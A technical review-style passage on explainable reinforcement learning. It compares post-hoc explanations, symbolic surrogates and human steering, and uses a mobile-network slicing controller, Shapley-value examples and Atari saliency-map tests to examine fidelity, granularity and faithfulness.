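# Post-hoc explanations, symbolic surrogates and human steering in explainable reinforcement learning: strengths, failures and trade-offs

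## Explaining a learned policy: the problem and three approaches

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Such agents have beaten professional players at Go and poker, and engineers have tried them on robots, power grids and mobile networks. But it is hard to explain why an agent chose a particular action, because the choice depends on many thousands of numerical weights, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning work on this problem. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers from the field.

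*Towards transparent 6G AI-RAN* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods for mobile networks into three approaches: explaining a trained policy after the fact, copying it into readable rules, and letting people steer it. Guo and colleagues argue that each approach has its own weakness, so a good system should combine all three.

### States, actions, reward and return

Researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states *s*, a set of actions *a*, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function r(s, a) that scores the immediate result with a single number. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It maps each state to an action, or to a probability for every action.

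Training does not aim at the highest reward at each step. It aims at the highest return, the discounted sum of all rewards to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Two functions describe how good a policy is. The state-value function V(*s*) is the return the agent can expect from state *s* if it follows its policy. The action-value function Q(*s*, *a*) is the return it can expect if it takes action *a* first and follows its policy from then on. The more Q differs between actions in a state, the more expected return the agent can lose by choosing the wrong one.

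In *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a review of 189 studies, Bekkemoen (2023) argues that reinforcement learning needs its own explanation methods. An image classifier learns from independent examples, each labelled with the correct answer, whereas a reinforcement learning agent may get feedback many steps late, and its actions help determine which states it meets next.

### A controller for three mobile services

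*EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) studies a controller that illustrates these terms. It manages a base station's radio spectrum, a 10 MHz channel divided into 50 resource blocks. Three services, called slices by network engineers, compete for the blocks: high-speed data such as video, ultra-reliable, low-delay traffic such as commands to a machine, and traffic from large numbers of sensors. In the main test traffic, a high-speed user receives a steady 4 Mbit/s, while low-delay and sensor users receive irregular streams that average about 89 and 45 kbit/s respectively.

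The state comes from three measurements that the base station reports for each of the three services: the bitrate, the number of packets sent and the number of bytes waiting in the queue. The controller takes in ten readings of each, which makes 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 numbers. A separate neural network, an autoencoder, compresses these into 9, and the policy network receives only those 9.

In each action, the controller decides how many blocks each service gets and which of three scheduling rules the service uses to share them among its users. One recorded action gives 36 blocks to high-speed data, 3 to the sensors and 11 to the low-delay service. The effect shows up in the measurements 250 milliseconds later. *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) still uses this set-up, with the same three services and the same 50 blocks, bundled into 17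 groups. There are 171 ways to divide 17 groups among three services and 27 ways to assign the scheduling rules, so such a controller can choose from up to 4,617 actions.

The reward is a weighted sum of three averages, one for each service: the bitrate of high-speed data, the packets the sensor service sends, and the queue of the low-delay service. The weight on the queue is negative because a long queue means delay. Fiandrino and colleagues examined two versions of the controller, one with the most weight on high-speed data and the other on low delay. Collecting the training data took two and a half months.

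This system is small by the field's standards, but it is already hard to interpret, partly because its policy network receives nine unnamed, compressed quantities instead of measurements an operator understands, such as "bytes waiting in the low-delay queue". A method that ranks the network's inputs by importance can rank only those nine quantities.

A decision can also affect reward after a delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that moving three blocks from high-speed data to the low-delay service lowers reward by 1 unit immediately but raises it by 0.5 units in each of the next four steps, because no queue builds up. With γ = 0.9, the later gains are worth 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66), or about 1.55, so the move is worthwhile. With γ = 0.5, they are worth only about 0.47, less than the initial loss. The measurements at the moment of the decision are the same in both cases, so an explanation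 that refers only to them leaves out the discounted future gains that made the move worthwhile.

The states also depend on earlier actions. A long queue may result from too small an allocation a second earlier, so when the controller changes its actions, it is hard to tell whether it is responding to the traffic or to the effects of its own earlier decisions. Because every action has two parts, an operator who sees the bitrate rise also cannot easily tell whether the extra blocks or the new scheduling rule caused the increase. Fiandrino and colleagues give the compression, the dependence on earlier actions and the two-part actions as the reasons why off-the-shelf explanation tools do not transfer to such controllers.

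### Three approaches and the questions they answer

A post-hoc explanation is made after a policy has been trained and does not change the policy. It is usually meant to explain why the policy took a particular action. For example, an operator might see the low-delay service jump from 3 blocks to 11 and want to know the cause. An attribution method gives each input a score. Shapley values, the best-known kind, average an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. A counterfactual gives the smallest change that would have led to a different action, such as that the service would have stayed at 3 blocks if a queue had been below a certain length. Both explanations are local because they concern one decision. A global explanation describes the policy's behaviour as a whole, for instance by ranking the inputs over thousands of decisions.

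A symbolic surrogate is a readable model, such as a decision tree, a list of rules, a program or a formula, that an engineer fits to imitate the neural policy. It describes what the policy does in general. A surrogate of the controller might contain the rule "if the low-delay queue is growing, give that service at least 11 blocks". A person can work through such rules by hand, a property researchers call simulatability, and can try them on imagined traffic before anything happens in the live network.

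Human-in-the-loop steering changes what the agent does or learns. People rate its behaviour, say which of two behaviours they prefer, override it, or write rules that it must obey. Bekkemoen's list of six questions that users ask includes how to get the agent to do something else, given the current state. The answer to that question is a counterfactual, which shows how the state would have to differ for the policy to choose otherwise, but an operator who thinks that the policy itself is wrong needs steering.

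The three approaches overlap. *SymbXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) studies the same three-service controller and a second one that chooses which users a base station with many antennas serves at each step. The software turns each number into a logical term, such as "the queue grew, and is now in the top quarter of its range", and draws a graph of which symbolic actions follow which. Operators can then write rules in the same notation, and the software replaces an action with a better one from the agent's past. In experiments, this raised the median total reward by 12 per cent over the unaided agent. The same system therefore explains decisions after the fact in symbols and lets people steer the agent. Guo and colleagues list it under symbolic surrogates, although its graph records what the agent did and does not imitate the policy.

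Other surveys divide the field differently, and Saulières finds no agreement among them. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classify explanations by what they refer to: the features behind a single action, the training experience and the task, or long-term behaviour. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, divide methods into those that explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. Saulières classifies methods by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of steps or one action) and how. Human steering has no settled place in these schemes. Bekkemoen treats it as a neighbouring field, while Qing and colleagues complain that earlier surveys neglected human participation and add a chapter on it. Guo and colleagues chose to rank it equally with the two kinds of explanation, but many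 researchers in the field would classify it differently.

### Readable copies, readable policies, and two meanings of accuracy

A surrogate is easy to confuse with a policy that was readable from the start, since either may be a decision tree with twenty leaves. The difference is that a surrogate describes, more or less accurately, a neural network that goes on making the decisions, whereas an inherently readable policy makes the decisions itself. In mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car has to get out of a valley, one inherently readable policy contains the rule that a car on the right slope, moving fast to the right, should accelerate forwards. There is no need to check whether that rule describes the agent correctly, because the agent consists of such rules. Saulières counts 34 works on surrogates and 54 on inherently readable policies, though 20 of the 54 concern policies built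 in layers, and only 12 of those 20 had readability as an aim.

According to Milani and colleagues, a surrogate explains "the approximated model, not the original policy". Bekkemoen gives the usual reason for using surrogates anyway, which is that researchers have tested inherently readable policies mainly on tasks with a few meaningful inputs, and on harder tasks the trees can grow too deep and the rule lists too long to follow. Bekkemoen also describes a limit that applies to every readable policy. Because a tree maps the present state to an action, reading it shows what triggers the action but not which later consequence made the rule worth learning. The operator who finds "growing queue, 11 blocks" in a tree still does not know that this rule saves 1.55 units of reward.

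An explanation can also be accurate in two senses, which Bekkemoen shows the literature does not keep apart. Fidelity most commonly means the share of states in which the surrogate chooses the same action as the policy it imitates. Faithfulness here means that an explanation correctly describes what the policy computes. A surrogate can have high fidelity without being faithful. Suppose a controller responds to the length of the queue, while its surrogate decides by the number of packets sent and agrees with the controller in 95 per cent of states. Under ordinary traffic the two quantities rise and fall together, so the surrogate usually chooses the same action for a different reason. If the traffic changes so that they no longer rise and fall together, the agreement collapses, and the 95 per cent figure would not have warned an operator who relied on the surrogate's rule.

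### The argument for combining the approaches

Guo and colleagues make their case in a single paragraph, which comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

- **Post-hoc explanation:** accounts of a complex model may stay high-level and lack the detail that a hard task calls for.
- **Surrogates:** they offer structured and more detailed reasoning, but may oversimplify the policy and so mislead.
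- **Human feedback:** it keeps the agent in line with what operators want, but can be subjective, inconsistent and slow, and therefore a bottleneck in real-time use.
- **Conclusion:** designers should balance the three according to the situation, and integrate them in one system.

The proposed integrated system is a loop. Explanations show operators why the agent made a decision and where it is unsure. Operators respond with feedback and constraints, and engineers update the policy or protect it from harmful changes. Surrogates help detect whether the policy has drifted from its purpose.

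The evidence for these premises is thin. Guo and colleagues cite no study and give no measurement in the paragraph that states them. Their summary table lists two or three references for each approach, but these are examples of the methods, not tests of the strengths and weaknesses listed beside them. Elsewhere in the survey they say that standardised comparisons with ordinary deep reinforcement learning, which would show how much computing and delay explanation adds on large real-world platforms, "remain scarce". They also qualify every weakness with "can" or "may". This makes the premises hard to deny, since some explanations are surely coarse and some people are surely slow. But the conclusion follows only if these weaknesses are typical of each approach and persist when engineers do the job well.

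The survey by Guo and colleagues is inconsistent about the weaknesses of post-hoc explanation. Its paragraph complains only of missing detail, while its table credits these methods with "High Fidelity" and faults them for the computation they need and for not guaranteeing that they identify causes. The paragraph and table can both be right, since "The controller mostly responds to the low-delay queue" may be true and still not explain why the service got 11 blocks and not 8. But an engineer could then use more computation to get a finer explanation, so the real weakness would be the computation required. Fiandrino and colleagues complained of too much detail, not too little, when they found Shapley values "too fine-grained and slow" on the three-service controller.

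The premise also depends on whether surrogates count as post-hoc explanations. Bekkemoen says they do, because an engineer makes them after training and leaves the original policy unchanged. Under that classification, Guo and colleagues would be saying that post-hoc explanations lack detail and that one kind of post-hoc explanation supplies it. Their first premise makes sense only if it refers to attributions, counterfactuals and similar methods.

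The running example gives some support to the premise that surrogates oversimplify. Fiandrino and colleagues trained decision trees to predict the controller's actions, and the trees were right 19 to 59 per cent of the time, depending on the configuration. This shows that oversimplification can be severe, but it is weak evidence about surrogates on easier tasks, because these trees had to predict a two-part action from nine unnamed numbers.

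The table's row on human feedback has a different problem. It mixes methods that need a person at hand with methods that don't. Guo and colleagues call the row "HITL & Assurance" (HITL means human-in-the-loop) and include both interactive learning and shields, which are filters that replace any action that would break a stated constraint. They list safety guarantees as a strength of the row and the need for rapid human feedback as a weakness. But the guarantees come from methods such as shields and the need for rapid feedback comes from interactive learning, so a method in the row need not have both.

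The difference is large for the three-service controller. Controllers of its class act on a cycle of between 10 milliseconds and 1 second, and *PACIFISTA* (2024), which studies conflicts between such controllers, includes some that issue a new division of the blocks every 250 milliseconds. No operator can approve four decisions a second, but an operator can write a rule once, such as "never give the low-delay service fewer than 3 blocks", and software can check every later action against it. Human slowness therefore matters only if the design requires a person to judge single actions while the network is running.

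### Trade-offs and defects

Guo and colleagues speak of "inherent trade-offs" between the approaches, and the word does a good deal of work in their argument. A trade-off exists when more of one good costs some of another, however competent the people involved. The size of a decision tree is an example. A tree with eight leaves fits on an index card. A tree with eight hundred can match the policy in many more states, and nobody can follow it. The engineer has to give up some readability or some fidelity, and the right choice depends on what the tree is for. (A single tree that is small and inaccurate does not prove the point. If a better fitting method produces an equally small tree that agrees with the policy more often, the old tree was just a poor one.)

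A plain defect is a shortcoming that brings no benefit. For example, an operator might rate the same allocation as good in the morning and bad in the afternoon, even though the traffic and goals are the same. The agent then learns from noisy ratings. A clearer rating scale would reduce the inconsistency without losing anything useful.

A designer looks for the best balance in a trade-off but needs to repair a defect, since mixing in a second method may only hide it. The premises of Guo and colleagues include both. Oversimplification in a surrogate is at least partly a trade-off for readability, inconsistent feedback is mostly a defect, and slowness depends on whether a person has to judge every action or only write the rules.

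Integration also relies on the assumption that the strengths of one approach make up for the weaknesses of another, which Guo and colleagues do not argue for. Sometimes they plausibly do, as when an attribution shows that a surrogate relies on the wrong input. But errors can also spread from one approach to another. An operator who corrects the agent based on an oversimplified tree carries the tree's mistake into the policy.

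## What post-hoc explanations report and what they omit

Most post-hoc methods produce a separate result for every decision, so their output is usually detailed, although Guo and colleagues complain that post-hoc explanations stay high-level. Much of the detail is lost later, when someone condenses the results into a chart. This loss is easier to understand by looking at what the four main families of methods compute: attributions, saliency maps, counterfactuals and summaries made from selected episodes.

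### Shapley values for a policy

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's payoff among its members. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which parties A and B hold 49 seats each and party C holds 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so all three have equal voting power and a Shapley value of one third each.

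When the method explains a policy, the inputs take the place of the parties, and the payoff is a number such as the probability of an action. With n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of inputs that excludes i, |C| is the number of inputs in C, and v(C) is the payoff when the policy has access to only those inputs. The right-hand bracket is the change in payoff from adding i to C, and the factorials weight the sets so that the result is the average change over every order in which the inputs could be added. The scores add up to the difference between the payoff with all inputs and the payoff with none.

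A neural network cannot run with half its inputs missing, so something has to stand in for them. The popular software package SHAP draws the missing values without regard to the known ones. For the three-service controller, this could combine a bitrate of zero with thousands of packets sent, and the network's response to such an impossible state means little. Beechey and colleagues instead average over the states that the policy actually visits and that share the known values:

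v(C) = Σ p(s′ | known values) π(s′, a)

The method of filling in missing values changes the scores. In the main example, a self-driving car passes two road signs and follows their arrows. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. With both readings hidden, the probability of turning right is 0.5. At the first sign, either reading identifies the junction, so direction and distance each get a score of 0.25 for the right turn, even if the car's program never uses distance. If the researchers had filled in the missing values independently, direction would have scored 0.5 and distance 0.

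The scores of Beechey and colleagues measure how much an input reveals about the action, which can differ from how much the network uses that input. They defend their choice by arguing that trained networks rarely ignore an input completely. That is probably true, but an operator who wants to know whether the controller responds to the queue or to something correlated with it needs the other version, even though it evaluates the network on impossible states.

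### Explaining actions, performance or predictions

Shapley values can also be computed for payoffs other than an action probability. Several earlier researchers had applied them to the agent's value function, its estimate of future return, but *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) showed that the resulting scores explain neither what the agent does nor how well it does. The paper proposed a third payoff, which is the return the agent would actually get if it had to act in the current state with some inputs hidden.

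The road-sign example shows how much the scores for the action, performance and the value estimate can differ. The car loses 1 point per move and earns 10 for reaching its destination. At the first junction, both turns reach the destination equally fast, so the return is 8 whatever the car sees. Both readings therefore score zero for performance, although they determined the action. At the second junction, a wrong turn ends the trip. The car earns 9 with a sign to read and 4 on average if it guesses, so each reading scores 2.5, half the difference. For the value estimate, each reading scores −0.25 at the first junction and +0.25 at the second, only because the car is closer to its destination there.

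In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. Its value estimate is always zero, so every square gets a score of zero, even when the agent must immediately block a winning line. An engineer who ran the standard software on the value function would conclude that nothing on the board mattered. The performance scores, however, identify the opponent's two marks as important.

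*BXRL* (2026) points out that performance scores can assign zero to an input that strongly affects how the environment behaves, if knowing that input does not help the agent choose an action.

### Saliency maps, counterfactuals and selected episodes

A saliency map is an attribution for images. It colours each part of an image, such as a video-game screen, by how much that part affects the network's output. Some methods alter a small patch of the image and measure how much the output changes. Others compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each pixel. These maps take less computation than Shapley values because they do not go through the combinations of inputs, but this makes them unreliable when two parts of the image carry the same information. If the self-driving car can use either the arrow or the distance, it still turns correctly when an engineer hides one of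 them, so a method that alters one thing at a time would mark both as irrelevant. Beechey and colleagues also object that some of these methods can give different scores to two models with identical outputs.

To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the state s′ closest to the present state s, by a distance d(s, s′), in which the policy chooses a different action. For the low-delay service's jump from 3 blocks to 11, it might find that the policy would have acted differently had the queue been 40 kilobytes instead of 60 (the figures are invented). Unlike an attribution, this gives the operator a threshold.

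The counterfactual depends on the distance d, however, and someone has to decide whether 20 kilobytes of queue is a larger change than 1 Mbit/s of bitrate. The new state may also be one that the network never reaches, because queues, packets and bitrates change together. A counterfactual describes one point on the boundary between two actions, so the threshold of 40 kilobytes may hold only at that level of traffic.

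The fourth family shows people what the agent does. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018, looks for the states where the choice of action matters most and shows short clips around them. It measures a state's importance as the gap between the best and the worst action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

At the car's first junction the gap is zero. At the second it is 10, because the correct turn is worth 9 and the wrong one −1. A summary with room for one clip would therefore show the second junction. The viewer would see the car turn left but would not learn what made it do so, or see the routine driving between the junctions.

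Stakes are only one criterion for choosing episodes. In *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) search for starting positions that lead to varied behaviour, and also consider how certain the policy is of its actions. The resulting episodes are more likely to include unusual cases in which the agent is uncertain. By their measures, these episodes represented the policy better than randomly chosen ones in grid worlds.

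### Averaging over states

An explanation loses granularity when it describes different situations, or whole policies, in the same way even though the actions differ. This can happen when someone averages over states, combines time steps, or groups inputs or actions. The loss is most obvious with averaging.

An input x is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Policy A raises the transmission power only when x is 1, and policy B raises it only when x is 0. With x hidden, each policy raises power half the time, so the baseline is 0.5. When x is 1, policy A always raises power, so x gets a score of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 for that action. Policy B does not raise power when x is 1, so x gets a score of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

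| | Score of x for policy A | Score of x for policy B |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| x = 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The policies take opposite actions in every state and their local scores have opposite signs, but both global figures are the same for the two policies. The zeros are expected, since Beechey and colleagues prove that the average score of any input for any action is zero when each state is weighted by how often the policy visits it. Analysts usually take absolute values before averaging, which removes the direction. An operator looking at a bar chart of average absolute scores, perhaps the most common global explanation, would learn that x matters but not whether the controller works properly or exactly backwards.

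The scores contain the information needed to tell A from B, but the chart doesn't show it. Plotting each score against the value of x would. This fix stops working when inputs interact. Suppose there is a second input z, also 0 or 1 with equal chance and independent of x. Policy C raises power when x and z differ, and policy D raises it when they match. Knowing only one input doesn't help predict the action, so the two inputs share the credit equally, and each scores +0.25 when the policy raises power and −0.25 when it does not. For each value of x, half the scores are +0.25 and half are −0.25 under both policies, so the plot for x is the same for C and D, as is the plot for z. The reader has to look at all four combinations of x and z instead, and twenty inputs that interact like this would have about a million combinations.

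### Too many explanations to read

An operator could read local explanations instead of averages, but they contain too many scores for anyone to assemble into an account of a controller's strategy, even if each score is exact. A controller that decides four times a second makes 14,400 decisions an hour. With nine inputs, that produces 129,600 scores an hour for the chosen actions alone.

*From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) argues that people cannot reproduce or predict an agent's behaviour from local Shapley values, but it does not test this on people. To address the problem, it clusters states by their Shapley values and fits a formula to the boundary between the clusters, which turns the explanations into a symbolic surrogate.

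Even experts can misinterpret a small set of exact Shapley values. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues wrote that a simulated taxi's y-coordinate contributed more to its performance than its x-coordinate because knowing y stopped it from trying to pick up passengers in the wrong place. Two years later, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. Their explanation had sounded convincing because it covered only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over.

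### Grouping inputs and actions

When there are thousands of inputs, Beechey and colleagues suggest scoring groups of them, which takes less computing and is easier to read, but opposite effects within a group can cancel. Suppose a long queue for the low-delay service adds 0.3 to the probability of giving that service more blocks, and a long sensor queue subtracts 0.3. If an engineer adds these scores under the heading "queues", the total is zero. In the three-service controller, the autoencoder does some of this grouping before any explanation begins.

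Simplifying actions causes the same problem. An engineer might reduce the controller's thousands of possible actions to "more for the low-delay service" and "less for the low-delay service". The explanation would then give the direction of a change but not its size.

Explaining only the chosen action also omits how a feature affects the other actions and the return. In one square of a small grid world, Beechey and colleagues found that the x-coordinate contributed more than the y-coordinate to the probability of the best move. But x also made the worst move more likely, and the two coordinates contributed equally to the return, so x was not more useful there.

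### Actions taken for a later benefit

The three-block move described earlier loses 1 unit of reward at once and gains 0.5 in each of the next four steps. A score for the action probability would correctly credit the long queue, but it would be the same if the gain were immediate, because the calculation does not use reward. A performance score does include later reward, but only as part of a single total. With γ = 0.9, the move is worth about 0.55 units overall. Another move that gained 0.55 at once and nothing afterwards would have the same value, so no explanation of the total could distinguish the delayed gain from the immediate one.

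*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits the total by time step. An ordinary value network outputs one number per action. The paper's network instead outputs a list of the rewards it expects at each coming step, with a last entry for everything beyond. For the block move, the discounted list would read −1, +0.45, +0.41, +0.36, +0.33, and the operator could see the immediate loss and the later gains. An engineer can also apply attribution to a single entry to find out which inputs matter for reward soon and which for reward later. The method requires retraining existing agents, but when Towers and colleagues did this with Atari agents, it had little effect on the agents' scores. The list contains the agent's expectations, which may be wrong.

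*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) examines stretches of behaviour instead of single moments. Its simulated robots pursue two goals at once, such as speed and saving energy, and a user sets the weight on each. For each weighting, the method records 25 episodes of up to 500 steps from the trained agent, with a random action 5 per cent of the time. It cuts the recordings into overlapping 20-step segments and groups similar ones with a clustering algorithm. It then trains a new policy to imitate all the recordings, and several more that each imitate the recordings with one cluster removed. If speed falls when a cluster is missing, that kind of behaviour probably contributed to speed.

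The clearest result comes from a running robot with equal weights on speed and energy. When the researchers removed one cluster, the return for speed rose by 34 per cent and the return for saving energy fell by 15 per cent. The segments in that cluster showed the robot taking small, slow hops. Removing a different cluster lowered the return for speed by 29 per cent and raised the return for saving energy by 11 per cent. These results reveal something about the robot's strategy that no score for a single state contains. In their discussion, Rajapakse and colleagues describe the effect of removing the first cluster the wrong way round, another sign that such scores are easy to misread.

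The results are harder to interpret when speed had three quarters of the weight. The researchers removed each of six clusters in turn, and neither return changed by more than 5 per cent. Perhaps no behaviour was especially important, or perhaps the remaining clusters could stand in for the missing one. The test cannot distinguish these possibilities because it removes only one cluster at a time, the same limitation as hiding one road-sign reading at a time.

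The imitating policy also differs from the agent it is supposed to represent. In a swimming task with most of the weight on energy, the imitator scored 69.8 for speed and the agent 51.3. That gap is 26 per cent of the imitator's score, nearly as large as the biggest effect of removing a cluster, which was 28 per cent. Rajapakse and colleagues do not report how much results varied across repeated training runs, so the smaller effects could be noise. The method requires a lot of training, with 15 new policies for the running robot alone. It also does not identify which action within a 20-step segment led to the reward.

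### What post-hoc methods do well

Unless the method needs retraining, as that of Towers and colleagues does, post-hoc explanation by definition does not reduce the agent's performance.

The methods also apply widely. The Shapley scores for behaviour need only the policy's action probabilities and a record of the states it visits, so they work for good and bad policies alike. Beechey and colleagues computed scores for an agent that plays Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board, a game with about 175,000 states. In two successive positions, one square scored far above the others. It was the only square whose number fixed the position of the second mine, whereas several squares revealed the first. Someone who only watched the agent play could easily have missed this.

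Some evidence suggests that explanations help with debugging. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) trains two extra value functions for a finished policy, one to estimate future reward and one to estimate the risk of breaking a safety constraint. It attaches both to a graph of the agent's typical situations and actions. A developer can use the graph to find states where the agent tends to choose risky actions, and attack the agent in them. At an attack rate of 50 per cent, this reduced one agent's safety by about 72 per cent. The researchers then added a shield and a separate safe policy, which made the agent much safer without retraining. The explanation helped them find a real weakness, although its risk estimates were off by as much as a third.

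### A network controller that refuses requests it could serve

*Verifying Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Network Slice Admission Control* (Asdikian, Amro and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to investigate a puzzling pattern in an agent's decisions. The agent decides whether a 15-node network should accept each request for a slice, a reserved share of computing power and bandwidth. Fifty requests arrive one at a time, and accepted slices stay until the episode ends. For every decision, an exact solver checked whether the requested slice would have fitted.

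The agent accepted 42 per cent of requests, all of which fitted. It refused 29 per cent that did not fit and the remaining 29 per cent, for which the solver found room.

To explain these unnecessary refusals, Asdikian and colleagues averaged the absolute scores of the agent's 14 inputs. The highest averages belonged to inputs that describe the network: how well connected its nodes are, how many links are in use, and how much bandwidth and computing power is free. The size of the request came near the bottom. They suggest that this is because the requests were all fairly similar. (Their chart runs up to 6, although a contribution to a probability cannot exceed 1, so its bars are useful only for comparison with each other.)

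An average of absolute values leaves out direction, as policies A and B showed, so the researchers also plotted the individual scores. Low free capacity mostly pushed the agent towards refusal, which makes sense. The numbers of nodes and links in use were high in nearly all of these cases, but they sometimes pushed towards refusal and sometimes towards acceptance. Asdikian and colleagues conclude that the effect of these numbers depends on the other inputs. Policies C and D have the same pattern, and the plot cannot show how the effect depends on those inputs.

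The operator learns that the agent is cautious when the network is crowded, but not why it is too cautious. The reward function may explain why, though the researchers do not discuss this. A correct refusal earns 0.4, an acceptance that does not fit loses 0.4, an unnecessary refusal earns 0, and a successful acceptance earns between 0 and 1, depending on the request. The agent sees 14 summary figures and no map of the network, so it often cannot be sure that a request will fit. If a request would earn 0.5 and fits with probability p, then, ignoring later effects, refusing it earns 0.4(1 − p) on average and accepting it earns 0.5p − 0.4(1 − p). Accepting is better only if p is above about 0.62. The reward therefore encourages the agent to refuse some requests that would probably fit.

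No input score could have revealed this, because the reward function is not an input. The network also has a memory of earlier requests, which none of the 14 scores covers. Asdikian and colleagues say that their explanations give operators "actionable insights", but they neither tried to repair the policy nor tested the explanations on operators. If the reward is the cause, the useful action would be to change the 0.4, but the charts do not suggest that change.

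### The cost of computing Shapley values

An exact Shapley explanation needs a payoff for every subset of the inputs, and each payoff is an average over states. With n inputs, the work per explanation therefore grows as 2ⁿ times the number of states. A small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 states, requires about 13,600 terms. A version with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states requires about 2 × 10²², too many to compute in practice.

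Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the scores instead. One network learns what the policy would do, on average, with any set of inputs hidden. A second uses the first to learn the Shapley values, and can then produce the scores for a new state in a single pass. For the largest Mastermind game, the two networks needed about 1.2 million and 0.7 million training updates. A version with 24 inputs needed roughly as many, so the training needed no longer rises steeply with the number of inputs. The researchers did not record the computing time. On the small game, replacing the first network with random samples of visited states halved the training and made the scores more accurate.

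Accuracy is harder to establish. In the small game, where exact values are available, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. That limit would still allow typical errors of about 0.1 (the square root of 0.01), which is large relative to a score of 0.25. In the large games, nobody can compute the exact values. The second network's training error there measures only how well it agrees with the first network, whose own errors remain unknown. The explaining networks also need updating while the policy is still learning. When Beechey and Şimşek updated them once or twice per policy update, the error jumped whenever the policy changed quickly. Ten updates per policy update kept the error fairly low.

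Calculating exact Shapley values over the three-service controller's 9 compressed inputs involves 512 subsets, which is feasible, although Fiandrino and colleagues found Shapley values too slow in practice. Over the 90 original measurements, the calculation would involve about 10²⁷ subsets, so the compression makes exact calculation feasible even though it makes the scores hard to interpret.

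## Testing whether a post-hoc explanation is true of the policy

Critics often merge two complaints about post-hoc explanations, that they are coarse and that they are false. An explanation such as "the controller mostly responds to the low-delay queue" is coarse. "The service got 11 blocks because its queue passed 60 kilobytes while sensor traffic was light" is detailed, but it may be false because the controller responded to something else. An engineer can refine a coarse explanation but has to discard a false one. Detail makes a false explanation more dangerous, because an operator is more likely to act on an exact threshold than on a vague remark.

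Experiments on saliency maps suggest nearly the opposite problem to the coarseness that Guo and colleagues criticize. The maps are full of detail, and people have drawn false conclusions from it.

### Four ways to check an explanation

Nobody knows in advance why a deep network made a decision, so researchers cannot check an explanation against a known answer. They have to work out what would follow if the explanation were true, then test whether it does.

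The most direct test is to change the thing the explanation points to and see whether the action changes. If a saliency map highlights the ball in a video game, the researcher moves the ball. Changing only one thing is difficult. Moving the player's figure across the screen, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy.

A second test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, and recomputes the map. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for image classifiers in 2018 and found that some popular methods failed it. The test can only reject a method, because a map that changes has met only a minimum requirement.

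Counterfactuals are easier to check because they make a definite prediction. Suppose the explanation is that the policy would have acted differently with a queue of 40 kilobytes instead of 60. An engineer can run the policy on that state and see whether the action changes. If 40 is the nearest value that changes the action, the policy should still choose the original action at 41. A counterfactual can pass both checks and still describe an unrealistic state. Olson and colleagues (2019) used a generative network to draw altered Atari screens on which the agent acts differently, but such a screen could show a situation that the game cannot produce.

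Finally, researchers can change the input too slightly for a person to notice and check whether the explanation stays the same. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, cites two earlier papers in which invisible changes to an image altered its saliency map. If the action probabilities also changed sharply, the map may correctly describe an unstable policy. If they stayed the same, the operator has two different explanations for the same decision and no good reason to prefer either.

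### Three claims about Atari agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, applied the first of these tests to game-playing agents. They began by surveying how researchers used saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 drew a total of 46 conclusions about agents from the maps. All 46 treated a bright region as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 were accompanied by further experiments. Some of the 46 were untestable, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

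To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues put them into a fixed form: object X is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise Y, which results in behaviour Z. They then used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can place every object at will. Toybox changes the game's state and then draws a normal screen, whereas most saliency methods blur or mask part of the screen and so produce images that the game never shows.

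The best-known claim concerns Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Successful agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel lights up on the map, so the agent seems to have learned to aim at tunnels. If it has, the bright spot should follow the tunnel wherever it goes. The tunnel became brighter when the researchers slid the wall right and dimmer when they slid it left. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern, so the brightness depended on where the tunnel was.

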